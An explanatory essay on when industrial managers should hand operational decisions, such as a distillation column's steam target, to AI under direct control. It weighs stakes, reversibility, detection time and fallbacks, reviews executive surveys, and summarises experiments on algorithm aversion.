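# When industrial managers let AI run operations: conditions, limits and decision criteria

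## What it means to hand over an operational decision

An operational decision is a recurring decision that keeps a business running, such as how far to open a valve, how much stock to order, or whether to release a change to live software. Managers have long left some of these decisions to machines, such as thermostats that switch boilers on automatically. Artificial intelligence (AI) widens the range because a system that learns from data can make choices that used to need an experienced person. Managers then have to decide whether a person should keep approving each choice or the system may act alone, which depends only partly on how good the system is.

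### One valve, three arrangements

One example is the steam supply to a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises, and the lighter components leave at the top. A valve sets the steam flow, which determines how much heat goes in and how fast liquid boils up the column, according to University at Buffalo teaching material for chemical engineering students. Too little steam leaves light material in the heavy product, while too much sends heavy material over the top and means the plant pays for heat it did not need.

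An ordinary controller can hold the steam flow at a chosen target by adjusting the valve without supervision. The operational decision is what that target should be. Someone has to raise or lower it when the feed changes, traditionally a control-room operator working from experience.

An AI system can take part in operations in three ways. In advisory mode, it recommends an action and a person decides whether to carry it out. For example, a screen shows a higher steam target, and the operator types it in or ignores it. With an approval step, the system prepares the change to the target, but the change takes effect only when the operator clicks to approve it. In direct control, the system carries out its own decisions without approval. Engineers call this "closed loop" because measurement, decision and action form a circle with no person inside it. The operator usually keeps an override, the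 power to change or stop what the system has decided.

In both advisory mode and the approval step, nothing happens until a person acts. But clicking to approve takes less thought than typing a number, and it can become a habit. Under direct control, the change goes ahead unless somebody steps in, so a column can be under direct control even with a full crew at the screens.

A manager who gives the system direct control can still set operating limits, the range of actions or conditions within which it may act. For the steam target, these might be a floor, a ceiling and a maximum change in any ten minutes. The manager therefore chooses a mode and a range together, and a narrow range can leave the system little freedom even under direct control. Some plants already use direct control. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of control equipment, reported that a chemical plant had formally adopted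 Yokogawa's AI to run a butadiene column whose valves experienced staff had been setting by hand.

### Who decides, and who lives with it

Several people usually share the decision to hand over. An executive decides whether to pay for the system and how large a loss the firm could bear. The plant manager, who is responsible for output and injuries on the site, tends to give the go-ahead. Imubit, which sells AI for process plants, says its system first makes recommendations for one to two weeks without sending any targets to the plant's controls. Plant management then authorises direct control, after operators have been trained and engineers have installed safety interlocks, which block dangerous actions. Because this is a vendor's account of how an installation should go, it is decent evidence of who approves the handover but much weaker evidence of how long a cautious manager takes to approve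 it.

The safety engineer can delay the handover. In the United States, the process-safety standard of OSHA, the federal workplace-safety regulator, requires employers at plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to keep written procedures for changes to technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before any such change, the employer must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the time it needs, and the authorisation it requires. The standard leaves the employer to decide who gives that authorisation. Guidance for PERA, a reference model for designing industrial enterprises, recommends a similar process for any later change in how work is divided between people and machines. On that view, moving the steam target from an approval step to direct control is a change to the plant, even if no equipment is altered.

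Operators come last in this chain. Under the OSHA provision on changes, the employer must inform and train them before the altered process starts up, but the provision does not require their consent.

Yet the operator is on shift when something goes wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described how automating an industrial process can expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. It discussed the usual design of the time, which left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Under that arrangement, an operator who has not chosen a steam target for a year must choose one when the column is behaving strangely. An executive who counts the operator hours that direct control saves may overlook the practice that operators lose.

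### What there is to weigh

Stakes are how much harm or loss a wrong decision can cause. For the steam target, the everyday loss is wasted energy and product that fails its specification. The plant's response can increase the loss, so the size of the first mistake is a poor guide to the total loss. Jim Riggs, writing on column control, describes how impurities in the products rise sharply after a sudden drop in steam pressure. When the pressure comes back, badly tuned controllers can amplify the upset, and operators then have to take them off-line, which greatly lengthens the period of bad product.

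Reversibility is how fully, quickly and cheaply a firm can undo a wrong decision. An operator can restore a steam target in seconds, but the column takes longer to recover. The product that left in the meantime is already in a tank, and the plant may be able to reprocess it at a cost. People who call a decision reversible often mean only the action, so it helps to ask separately whether the consequences can be undone.

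Detection time is how long a wrong decision stands before someone or something notices it. On a column that separates propylene from propane, Riggs gives the purity of the main product a time constant of about two hours, so roughly 63 percent of the eventual change has appeared by then. If the column follows the simplest textbook curve, only about 8 percent has appeared after ten minutes. A faster analyser does little about this because the delay is in the process itself. Riggs finds that lengthening the measuring cycle from five minutes to ten makes no significant difference to control on such a column.

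A fallback is the older method of control that takes over when someone switches off the AI system. For the column, it is the ordinary controller plus an operator who chooses the target. A fallback can deteriorate before it is needed. The US and Australian cyber-security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, warn in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails.

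Risk tolerance is how large a loss, and how high a chance of it, a firm will accept for a given gain. Unlike the other criteria, it describes the firm rather than the decision. Two companies with identical columns can reasonably choose different modes if one has a month of product in storage and the other has a customer waiting for delivery.

### Two earlier statements of the criteria

Engineers studied this choice well before the current wave of AI. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides the work into four parts: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each part can have its own level of automation, so a column may have fully automatic measurement while its steam target stays in advisory mode.

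A ten-step scale describes how far a computer takes over the choice of action. At the first step, the computer offers no help. At the fifth, the approval step, it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the sixth, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts, and at the tenth, it acts and ignores the human. Direct control covers steps six to ten, including the veto window, a compromise that a simple choice between "approve" and "automate" leaves out.

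To choose a level of automation, Parasuraman and colleagues first considered its effects on the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. If a design passed that test, they then considered the automation's reliability and the cost of its outcomes. A business case for an AI system would probably reverse this order, and might not mention the operator's awareness at all.

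The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016) quotes a shareholder letter in which Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, separated decisions that are "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible" from the larger number that people can reverse. He called the irreversible ones Type 1, or one-way doors, and the reversible ones Type 2, or two-way doors. Old School Value's *Jeff Bezos Letter Better than Warren Buffett’s?* reproduces the passage in which he wanted individuals or small groups with good judgement to make Type 2 decisions quickly. He complained that organisations, as they grow, put Type 2 decisions through the heavy Type 1 process and become slow and timid. His successor, Andy Jassy, restated the idea in a later Amazon letter: where a firm can reverse a decision with few consequences, people can decide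 quickly and locally.

Bezos's comparison of reversible decisions to two-way doors is appealing to a manager with a queue of valve changes to approve, but it doesn't account for time. He was writing about choices that people make, mostly only once. An operational decision recurs every few minutes, so a small, reversible mistake can become a large one if it repeats for a week before anyone notices.

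A manager can reverse the handover at any time while the operators can still run the column by hand. Once the people who knew how have retired, reversing it requires hiring and training, so the handover can become nearly irreversible without anyone deciding that it should.

### A rule for dropping the approval step

A little arithmetic shows how the criteria fit together. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers, and no plant is known to use it in this form. Suppose that:

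- c is the cost of one review, including the delay it causes
- p is the chance that a given decision contains a serious error
- q is the share of such errors that a reviewer catches
- l is the loss per hour while the error stands
- T is the number of hours until someone notices the error and undoes it
- R is the loss that nobody can undo

A serious error that gets through costs l × T + R. With no reviewer, the average loss per decision is p × (l × T + R). With a reviewer, the errors that slip past cost p × (1 − q) × (l × T + R) on average, and the firm also pays c every time. Subtract one from the other, and dropping the approval step pays when

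c > p × q × (l × T + R)

The stakes affect l and R, detection time affects T, and reversibility affects both T and R. A good fallback shortens T. The system's track record is the evidence for p.

Suppose a review of the steam target costs $5, one decision in a thousand contains a serious error, and the reviewer catches 60 percent of these errors. Each error costs $500 an hour and lasts four hours, and the firm can undo everything afterwards, so R is zero. A review then avoids an average loss of $1.20 (0.001 × 0.6 × $2,000), which is less than its $5 cost, so the manager should drop it. If the system sets a new target every five minutes, or 288 times a day, the plant spends $1,440 a day on reviews to avoid losses of about $346.

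If the same error could also wreck equipment worth $1,000,000, the avoided loss rises to 0.001 × 0.6 × $1,002,000, or $601.20, which is far more than the review costs. The AI system is the same in both cases, with an error rate of one in a thousand. With these figures, the review becomes worth its cost when the irreversible loss, R, exceeds about $6,300 or, if R is zero, when an error can go uncorrected for more than about 17 hours.

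*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a fuller criterion of this kind for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Like the simple rule, it uses average costs, but it also includes false alarms. In a review, a false alarm occurs when the reviewer rejects a good action. If that happens in 2 percent of cases and each rejection forfeits $50 of savings, the review costs about another dollar per decision, and the left-hand side of the rule should include it.

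The reviewer's catch rate, q, is the term a manager is most likely to overestimate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a measurement from software, based on a trial with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, an AI agent for programming. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions in other software by itself. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands overall, about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

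Put those catch rates into the invented example and the approval step loses most of its value:

| Share of errors caught (q) | Loss avoided per review, R = 0 | Loss avoided per review, R = $1,000,000 | R above which a $5 review pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $1.20 | $601.20 | about $6,300 |
| 17% | $0.34 | $170.34 | about $27,400 |
| 5% | $0.10 | $50.10 | about $98,000 |

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish a poor score for human reviewers, since the post announced a product that replaces them. The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, and an engineer overseeing a real column might do better. Still, one would expect anybody clicking through routine requests to get worse over a session, as the testers did. Even at 5 percent, the review in the million-dollar case is worth ten times what it costs. Anthropic itself advises people to review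 high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

According to the same post, users of Claude Code reject 3 percent of individual permission requests but 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. Some of that gap must come from plans being more debatable than single commands, but the gap still suggests that an operator might be more useful approving the operating limits for a shift than approving 288 steam targets a day.

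### Where the arithmetic runs out

Managers rarely know p, the probability that a decision contains a serious error. If a system makes n independent decisions without a serious error, managers can be 95 percent confident only that p is below about 3/n. Supporting a claim that p is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 decisions without a serious error. At one decision every five minutes, the column reaches that number in ten and a half days. However, ten days in May cover only one kind of weather and perhaps one kind of feed, so they provide very little evidence of how the system will perform in January.

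Errors may also be linked. Suppose a firm runs the same AI system on 1,000 valves, and each valve has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $2,000 error on any day. The average loss is $2,000 a day whether or not the errors are linked. If they are independent, the firm sees between zero and three errors on nearly every day and budgets for them. If every copy fails under the same conditions, the firm sees no errors for two or three years and then loses $2 million in a day. A decision rule based on average loss gives the same answer in both cases, though few finance directors would treat them as equivalent.

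T also changes after the handover. An operator who approves each target has looked at the column recently, but may stop looking once approvals end. CISA and ASD's ACSC caution that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. A manager who justifies ending approvals with the four-hour figure from the approval period is probably underestimating T.

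The hardest case is a loss the firm could not survive. Suppose the chance of error is one in a million, the irreversible loss is $1 billion, and the reviewer catches 60 percent of errors. The review saves $600 on average. If it requires stopping the process to inspect something, at a cost of $1,000, the rule favours dropping the review. But a firm worth $300 million would not survive the loss, so later savings could not make up for it. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than average cost, and a firm in this position needs one. It might set the largest loss it can bear and refuse any arrangement in which the chance of exceeding that loss is above some very small figure.

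Keeping the approval step does not meet such a test when the reviewer misses 40 percent of the errors. The million-dollar steam example has a milder version of the same problem. Review is the better choice there under the rule, but the errors the reviewer misses still cost an average of $400.80 per decision, or about $115,000 a day. The rule only compares an AI system that has a reviewer with the same system without one, and no plant would accept either here. The manager would have to tighten the operating limits until the system cannot choose the dangerous setting, or install a safety instrumented system, which is separate equipment that brings the plant to a safe state whatever the normal controls do. If neither is possible, the operator continues to choose the steam target.

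## What executives say in surveys

Executives seldom publish the error rates or loss limits they used in deciding to drop an approval step, but in 2025 and 2026 companies that sell AI software and advice surveyed thousands of them about how much they would let AI decide. The share who seemed willing ranged from 6 percent to about 75 percent. Much of that variation comes from differences in the questions, so the percentages are hard to interpret without the wording.

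### Forecasts and practice in manufacturing

The boldest forecast for factories comes from a survey published in December 2025 by TCS (Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT-services company) and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm. Of the 216 senior leaders surveyed in North America and Europe, in industries from cars to chemicals, 74 percent expected AI agents to manage 11 to 50 percent of routine production decisions by 2028.

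The press release leaves open whether a person would still approve those decisions. Smart Industry's *Study* (2025), a trade-press article on the same survey, describes the agents as managing them "without human approval". The phrase may come from the full study. If respondents never saw that phrase, some of them probably imagined an agent that drafts a production schedule for a planner to approve.

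A share of decisions is also an odd thing to estimate, because it counts every decision equally. The steam target on a distillation column would count 288 times a day, while a decision to shut the column down would count once. A plant could reach 50 percent by handing over its most frequent and least dangerous decisions. According to Smart Industry, 61 percent of the leaders still relied on older protections such as extra safety stock. Keeping extra stock seems sensible while an agent places the orders, since it gives the firm time to find a bad order.

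Current use of AI for direct control appears more limited. For *AI in Manufacturing 2026* (2026), Deloitte asked more than 140 manufacturers which kinds of AI they use. The figures were 42 percent for machine learning, 40 percent for generative and agentic AI, and 18 percent for "Physical AI / closed-loop systems". The last category is Deloitte's closest measure of direct control, though it presumably includes robots as well. The three figures add up to exactly 100, so they may be shares of the technology in use rather than shares of firms. If they are shares of firms, 18 percent is about 25 manufacturers, and a firm may need only one such machine on one line to be counted.

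Fallbacks appear to be rarer still. Grant Thornton's *Manufacturing insights* (2026) reports that only 7 percent of manufacturers have a tested AI incident response plan, meaning a rehearsed procedure for when an AI system goes wrong, while 62 percent are focusing AI on operations. The gap is alarming, but 48 percent of the manufacturers were still only piloting AI and may have had little to rehearse. A plant whose emergency procedures already cover a failed controller may also have a good fallback that nobody calls an AI plan.

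Energy and chemical companies describe themselves as much further along. Schneider Electric, which sells industrial control equipment, commissioned a survey of 400 people in 12 countries. The respondents included plant managers as well as senior executives (Soyka, 2026, *Global Autonomous Adoption*). According to Control Global's *Energy, chemicals industries race to fully automate*, they placed their organisations at 3.52 on a five-level scale, which a Schneider executive described as 70 percent autonomy.

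The 70 percent figure is the score of 3.52 divided by five. Since the lowest level, 1, means no autonomous operation, the score is about 63 percent of the way up the scale. Neither percentage is a share of decisions. At level 3, just below that score, technology controls specific situations and alerts people when something unexpected happens. An ordinary controller that holds a steam flow at its target does roughly the same thing without AI.

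Manufacturers' stated preferences depend on whether a survey offers an option between human control and full autonomy. Smart Industry's *New survey says manufacturers prefer AI copilots over autonomous agents* covers a survey of 369 manufacturers sponsored by the software company Rootstock, whose marketing chief, Raj Badarinath, wrote the article. In the 2024 results, 53 percent preferred copilots, which leave decisions with people, 22 percent preferred autonomous agents, which Badarinath describes as working without human oversight, and 25 percent were unsure. Respondents who wanted an agent with operating limits and an override had no obvious answer to choose. The consultancy Protiviti included a middle option in the survey for *From Automation to Autonomy*. Across industries, 38 percent of respondents preferred semi-autonomous agents that act within defined limits, and manufacturing was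 among the sectors with strong support.

### Why the percentages differ

TCS (2026) reported in November that 10 percent of enterprises let AI agents execute decisions without human approval "across multiple functions or business areas". The survey covered 1,333 senior leaders in 25 countries, at companies with annual revenues of $500 million or more.

Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' *From the Edge to the Core* prints its question in full, which is unusual. In July 2025 this commercial research unit asked 603 members of the magazine's audience which statement best described their organisation's current trust in agentic AI:

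- 6 percent chose full trust to handle core processes from end to end, such as everything from finding a supplier to paying it
- 43 percent chose limited or routine operational tasks only
- 39 percent chose supervised uses, or complex processes outside the core
- 8 percent did not trust it for business operations, and 4 percent did not know

These options do not form an ordered scale. A plant manager who has let AI set a steam target unsupervised for two years would probably choose "limited or routine", and so might one who has only watched a demonstration.

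HFS Research's *Autonomy requires trust in AI* reports a survey, conducted with the business-services company Genpact, that asked 545 senior executives of large companies for the highest level of AI autonomy their enterprise was comfortable operating. Fourteen percent chose none, 34 percent assisted execution and 29 percent supervised autonomy. Another 22 percent accepted more, with 12 percent choosing autonomy within one domain and 10 percent broad autonomy.

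The figures are higher when managers describe the software in their own teams. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Between 54 and 59 percent, depending on the type of AI, said their AI either follows set rules without anyone routinely checking its actions or runs a process from start to finish without human approval. The published figure combines these two quite different permissions.

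Edelman Intelligence surveyed 1,100 business and technology leaders, some of them in manufacturing and energy, for the IT-services company Kyndryl (2026). The survey covered eight countries and ran from 24 March to 30 April 2026. *AI's second act is upon us* (Amla, 2026) presents the results on Kyndryl's behalf. Only 25 percent completely trusted AI to operate without human oversight, but 66 percent said AI already had permission to read and write in core systems of record without a person's approval. These are the databases that hold a firm's official version of its orders, accounts or stock.

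Suppose a chemical company lets AI run one distillation column under direct control and keeps an approval step everywhere else. Going by the wording, its answers would fall out roughly like this:

| Survey | What the figure covers | Result | Would the company count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services | Full trust with core processes | 6% | No, a steam target is a routine task |
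| TCS, November 2026 | No approval, across several functions | 10% | No, it has one function |
| HFS Research | Comfort with domain or broad autonomy | 22% | Possibly, as one domain |
| Kyndryl | Complete trust without oversight | 25% | Depends who answers |
| Pogorelec, on Vanson Bourne | Machine learning that acts without routine review or approval | 56% | Yes |
| Kyndryl | Write access to core systems without approval | 66% | Probably not, valve controls are not a system of record |
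| TCS with AWS, 2025 | Agents manage 11–50% of routine production decisions by 2028 | 74% | Only if it expects to hand over much more |

The same column places the company among the 56 percent, but not among the 6 percent or the 10 percent. Making a forecast is also easier than giving permission, because nobody loses product if the forecast is wrong.

A single word in a survey question can also affect the result. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that in a survey commissioned by the software company SAS, 66 percent of 2,700 decision-makers said they trust agentic AI. Kyndryl's 25 percent includes only those who said they trust AI completely and without oversight. The surveys that found 6 percent in July 2025 and 10 percent in November 2026 asked about different things, so the difference between them is not evidence of growth.

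### Who pays for the surveys

AWS was involved in both the 74 percent forecast and the 6 percent finding, which reached the press within a week of each other. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents*, names AWS as a sponsor of the Harvard survey alongside Workato, which sells automation software. Both results are good for sales, because the forecast may make manufacturers worry that competitors are about to hand over decisions to AI, and the trust figure may convince them that they need help before they can do the same.

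TCS announced its forecast alongside a new offering for autonomous monitoring in factories. Workato's chief information officer wrote in the foreword to the Harvard report that companies need "trusted orchestration", which is what Workato sells. A low trust figure can therefore serve a vendor's own interest.

The influence probably shows more in the choice of question, sample and headline than in the counting. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed only people whose organisations had at least considered agentic AI, which leaves out those most opposed to it and would tend to raise the 6 percent figure. Comparisons within one survey are more reliable than the individual percentages, because the same people answered both questions.

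### Access without complete trust

In Kyndryl's survey, 66 percent of respondents had granted write access and 25 percent had complete trust, so at least 41 percent had granted access without complete trust. HFS Research found a similar but smaller gap. Thirty-four percent of the enterprises it surveyed had deployed or were developing agents that carry out or coordinate multi-step work, while 22 percent were comfortable with domain or broad autonomy.

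This is not necessarily reckless. A plant manager doesn't completely trust a newly qualified operator either, but still lets that person adjust the steam within limits. A system also doesn't have to be infallible before a manager drops an approval step. Write access may mean very little, since even software that files an invoice in the right folder writes to a core system.

More worryingly, some organisations have write access without clear limits. Only 33 percent told Kyndryl that they have clear policies on which decisions AI can and cannot make. Since 66 percent have write access, at least 33 percent of the sample have that access but no clear policy. Just 27 percent use a registry and monitoring for all their AI systems, which directly affects detection time.

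Other surveys had similar findings. In a separate study of AI across industries, Deloitte found that about 80 percent of organisations lacked mature controls for agents, such as boundaries between decisions an agent may take alone and those that need approval. In a survey on IT operations by the monitoring company Dynatrace, 45 percent of respondents had trouble setting those boundaries. In the Vanson Bourne survey, a quarter of the companies that had deployed AI quickly reported that they had lost visibility, lost control or lost track of agents' permissions.

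Amla attributes leaders' decision to go ahead to a fear of missing out. Among manufacturers surveyed by Grant Thornton, 45 percent called competitive pressure the primary force behind their adoption of AI, which gives this explanation some support. A manager under that pressure may see delay as the larger risk. That judgement can be reasonable, but it is about the market and is not evidence that the system is reliable.

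### Executives and the people below them

The people who authorise direct control also seem to think more highly of AI than their staff do. In August 2026, Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI (Peck, 2026, *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*). Of the executives, 32.8 percent said they trust AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3 percent of staff who manage nobody.

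The managers in between came out at 34.8 percent. With 503 executives in the sample, a two-point difference is well within sampling error, so the break in Charter's data falls between people who manage and people who don't. Protiviti found a break higher up, with 31 percent of executives foreseeing fully autonomous agents, against 16 percent of mid-level leaders. It suggested that the mid-level leaders might be closer to the operational risks. Both results can be right, because a manager may prefer an AI's analysis to his own and still not expect it to run the warehouse.

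One explanation for the gap, and the one that should concern a board, is that leaders are further from the consequences. Another is that they get more from the tools. In BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), 60 percent of leaders who regularly use AI saved at least a workday a week, compared with 42 percent of office staff without managerial duties. Brian Elliott, a co-author of the Charter report, told Peck that AI is very good at executive summaries but not necessarily as good at the specific problem somebody has today, which is more often what junior staff face.

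Executives are aware of the difference. Those Kyndryl surveyed estimated that 50 percent of executive leaders were enthusiastically embracing AI, against 30 percent of entry-level employees. But these are guesses about other people's feelings. Peck also points out that Charter measured stated trust, not whether executives follow AI's advice when a decision matters.

Charter and BCG both report on office staff, not control-room operators. An operator beside a distillation column is closer to the consequences than anyone in those samples and might therefore be more cautious, but the surveys cannot confirm this.

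### The criteria that respondents name

When surveys ask what holds companies back, executives most often cite security and risk. The 1,333 leaders TCS surveyed ranked security, risk and governance as the leading factor in how and where they deploy AI, ahead of cost, speed and ease of deployment. In a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey that let respondents pick up to three challenges, the most common were cybersecurity and privacy (31 percent), the quality of data output (23 percent), and unready business processes and limited infrastructure (22 percent each).

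HFS Research came closer to the manager's actual choice when it asked what makes it hard to trust agents "with autonomous action". The answers were:

1. compliance or regulatory exposure (35 percent)
2. damage to reputation if agents act incorrectly (34 percent)
3. no mature testing or validation frameworks (32 percent)
4. blurred lines of accountability (31 percent)
5. incorrect or untrusted data (30 percent)
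6. lack of explainability (27 percent)
7. cultural discomfort with machine-led decisions (26 percent)

Compliance and reputation are kinds of stakes, and testing is how a firm builds a track record. With 545 respondents, the sampling error is about four percentage points, so the exact order of the first five answers is not very reliable.

Manufacturers worry more about disruption than about whether the AI is reliable. In Deloitte's survey, 79 percent cited the risk of operational disruption and 51 percent cited cybersecurity and data protection, but only 15 percent cited the reliability of the system or model. They may care more about the consequences of an error than its likelihood. They may equally have been thinking of the disruption of installing anything new in a running plant.

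A ranking of corporate concerns can hide how accountability affects individual executives. Dayanand's *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* reports on a Harris Poll of 800 senior executives for the software company Dataiku. Chief data officers take 46 percent of the credit when AI succeeds and 56 percent of the blame when agents fail. This gives them a reason to keep an approval step even where dropping it would reduce the average loss. But 72 percent of the executives would approve an agent's critical decision without being able to review its reasoning. Such an approval identifies who is responsible for the decision but probably catches few errors.

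None of these lists includes reversibility, but a vice-president at a financial firm told HFS Research in an interview that hesitation begins when the system may do something "that can't be quietly reversed".

*45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* (Gillespie, 2026) reports on a July 2026 survey of 518 US executives by the automation company Zapier. Sixty-six percent said their companies based approval policies on regulation, and 62 percent said the policies varied by department. Fifty-two percent said the need for human approval depended on whether an action could be undone, and 49 percent said their companies set thresholds by dollar value or business impact. The difference between these last two figures is within the margin of error of about four points, but both approaches were less common than basing policies on regulation.

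Zapier sells approval tools and surveyed only companies that already had a written AI policy, so half is probably a high estimate for firms in general. The survey also covered only office work. Zapier did not ask about detection time, and the published results of the other surveys don't include it either.

The same executives disagreed about how much approval to require. Fifteen percent said their companies' AI tasks run without approval, 30 percent step in only for high-stakes actions, 29 percent approve most actions, and 26 percent approve every action that a person can feasibly review. Gillespie argues that this last group spends more without getting better output, but the article includes no comparison of output to support that.

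Thirty-eight percent said their company had suffered some harm after using AI without human review. Of those, 49 percent thought their workplace now had too much oversight of AI, compared with 9 percent at companies that had no such harm. Gillespie suggests that overloaded reviewers may let errors through, or that companies that watch closely may notice more of them. Another possibility is that the companies added checks after the harm and people resent them.

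Zapier also asked which actions executives would let AI take without notifying them first. Seventy-nine percent would let it update a customer record, 72 percent schedule an outside meeting, 61 percent post on the company's social media, and 60 percent approve a budget line under $1,000. Gillespie interprets this as executives becoming less comfortable as the stakes rise. But the tasks also differ in how easily a firm can undo them. An employee can restore a customer record in a minute, but people will already have seen a bad post by the time someone deletes it. A survey would have to vary the size of the loss and its permanence separately to show which one executives were reacting to.

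## Experiments on stakes, visible errors and blame

Surveys such as Zapier's compare tasks that differ in several ways at once. An experiment can keep the task the same, change one condition and record what people choose. Most of the relevant experiments study algorithm aversion, which here means choosing a human over an algorithm despite knowing that the algorithm performs at least as well. Some researchers use the term for any dislike of algorithms, but the narrower meaning is more useful to a firm because it excludes reasonable caution, such as a plant manager rejecting a system with a poor record.

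### Higher stakes, more refusals

*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people refuse a better algorithm more often when failure would be serious. The participants were 143 students at a German university, not managers, but each played a businessperson choosing whether an algorithm would carry out a service for customers. Each student saw only one of six services. Three could do grave harm: driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. The others were matchmaking, choosing recipes for meal boxes and forecasting the weather.

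In every version, the algorithm succeeded 70 percent of the time and the human experts 60 percent. Students received €2 for turning up and another €4 if the service they chose succeeded. To determine this, they drew a card from a pack in which the share of winning cards matched that service's success rate. Choosing the experts therefore cost a student 40 cents on average, whether the scenario involved scans or recipes.

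Even so, 39 percent chose the experts. The share was 29.2 percent for the three minor services and 49.3 percent for the three serious ones. Filiz and colleagues had thought people might consider serious decisions more carefully and so make this mistake less often, but they made it more often.

They call the result a "tragedy" because people refuse the better option where failure does the most damage. Choosing the experts leads to ten more failures in every hundred decisions. This raises the average cost of a decision by $100 if a failure costs $1,000, and by $100,000 if it costs $1 million.

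This arithmetic assumes that a failure costs the same whether the algorithm or an expert causes it, which may not be true in a plant. An experienced operator who picks a bad steam target may soon notice the column running badly, while an AI system outside the conditions it was trained on might hold a bad target for hours. With success rates of 70 percent for the algorithm and 60 percent for the experts, relying on the experts costs less once the algorithm's average failure costs over a third more than theirs. A manager could also reasonably refuse the algorithm if its 70 percent came from routine cases and the decision at hand was unusual, or if many copies of it would fail together. None of these reasons applied to the students, who knew the exact odds and earned nothing whether the algorithm or the experts failed.

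Participants may have been reacting to something other than the stakes. A criminal case, unlike a recipe, raises a moral question about who should judge a person. In 2020, people were also used to computers forecasting the weather but not driving taxis. When Filiz and colleagues regrouped the services by how widely people already used algorithms for them, they found a smaller gap that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The design therefore doesn't separate the effect of the stakes from that of the algorithms' track record.

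A follow-up by Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, removed most of that mixture. In 2024, 150 students at the same university, acting for an imaginary large company, chose between a management consultant with a 60 percent success rate and a computer program with a 70 percent success rate. A success paid €1. Half the students read that the decision would barely affect turnover and profit. The other half read that failure would severely affect both and threaten the company's existence. In the low-stakes group, 17.3 percent chose the consultant, compared with 30.7 percent in the high-stakes group.

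A gap that large would arise by chance about 6 times in 100 if the stakes made no difference, so the evidence is only suggestive. The gap was much wider among the 99 business students, of whom 11.5 percent chose the consultant when little was at stake and 36.2 percent when the company might fail. Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest that these students may have been more familiar with business decisions. But the published counts leave 51 students from other faculties, and among them the share choosing the consultant fell, from 7 of 23 when little was at stake to 6 of 28 when the company might fail. Those groups are very small, but their results are a good reason not to assume that managers would choose as the business students did.

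On balance, higher stakes probably make people refuse a better algorithm more often. It is still unclear whether the size of the loss or its permanence drives this, because the serious version of the 2024 story involved bankruptcy, which is both a large loss and a permanent one.

### Visible errors and the power to adjust

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave the phenomenon its name. Its five studies tested research participants rather than managers running a business. Participants saw an algorithm, a human, both or neither make forecasts, then chose whether the algorithm's or the human's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. The paper attributes this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after both make the same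 mistake.

If a plant tries to build a track record by running the AI in advisory mode, its operators will see every bad recommendation as well as the good ones. If they react as those participants did, a successful trial could leave them less willing to hand over control.

Three years later, the same researchers tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018). More participants chose to use a statistical model when they could make small changes to its forecasts. Allowing such changes has since become standard advice for introducing an algorithm, so it matters whether the result holds up.

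It did in a preregistered test, one whose plan the researchers had published in advance. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, recruited people through Prolific, an online platform that pays research participants, and kept 280 after attention checks. They did not select for managers. Participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day, for a bonus of up to £5. They could use a model's help, and they knew that its average error was 80 bicycles.

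One group had to accept the model's predictions unchanged or do without them. A second could shift each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, and a third could change them freely. People in the first two groups chose once, before making 20 predictions, whether to use the model. Significantly more people in the second group chose it. The 50-bicycle limit was large relative to average demand, which was 190 bicycles an hour, but smaller than the model's average error.

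Half the participants also saw charts showing how temperature, hour and the other factors affected the predictions. Such explanations are a common selling point for AI systems, but here they made no significant difference to how many people chose the model. Each of the six groups had only 40 to 56 people, so Bohlen and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect.

For a distillation column, the equivalent would be to let the operator move the AI system's steam target up or down within a narrow band. A plant could combine this kind of restriction on the person, like the 50-bicycle rule, with operating limits on the system. However, someone who can adjust every prediction is still handling each one. The result is therefore decent evidence on how to get people to use a system in advisory mode or with an approval step, but weaker evidence on how to get them to drop the approval step.

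### What managers and practitioners choose

Business students and online volunteers may be poor stand-ins for managers. *Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making* (Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues, 2021) measured how much weight managers would give a machine in a joint decision. According to *Trust and AI weight* (2025), they accepted about 30 percent for the machine and kept 70 percent for themselves. That paper gives a range of 25 to 30 percent for the machine when it includes later work by the same group.

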